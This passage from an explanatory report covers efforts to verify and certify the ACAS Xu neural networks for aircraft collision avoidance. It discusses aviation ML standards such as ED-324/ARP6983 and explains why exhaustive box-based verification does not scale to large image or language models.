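The networks researchers have analysed come from an early prototype, and in 2024 Perotto still described the ACAS Xu policy as a huge table. Lopez, Johnson and colleagues wrote in *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021) that neural-network approximations of the table cannot be certified for aircraft unless they are exhaustively verified to be safe.

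Part of the difficulty is that aviation standards expect engineers to specify a system's behaviour and trace each requirement to the code. Machine learning instead infers functions from data, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Werner (2025) reports in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency was still developing its guidelines for certifiable AI systems in January 2025.

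A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing the industry's own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. That date has passed, and EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

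In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) used the committee's unfinished work to build an assurance case (a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence) for ACAS Xu. They warned that parts of the case might have to change to conform to the final standard.

### Features that large models lack

The box method relies on each ACAS Xu network having only five inputs, and even then the slower verifiers needed days for a single pair of speeds. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, like the grids described earlier, so the method is impractical for networks that take photographs or long prompts as input.

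Researchers can also look up the right advisory for every entry in the table with almost no effort. No such list of correct answers exists for the questions people ask a language model or the photographs an image classifier might receive, so nobody can map the regions where those models are wrong.

Finally, ACAS Xu has a fallback that answers within the same second. A large model can refuse to answer or pass the question to a person, who may be slow or not know the answer. The same approach is better suited to a network that controls a machine from a few sensor readings, or one that approximates a slow simulation that has few inputs.
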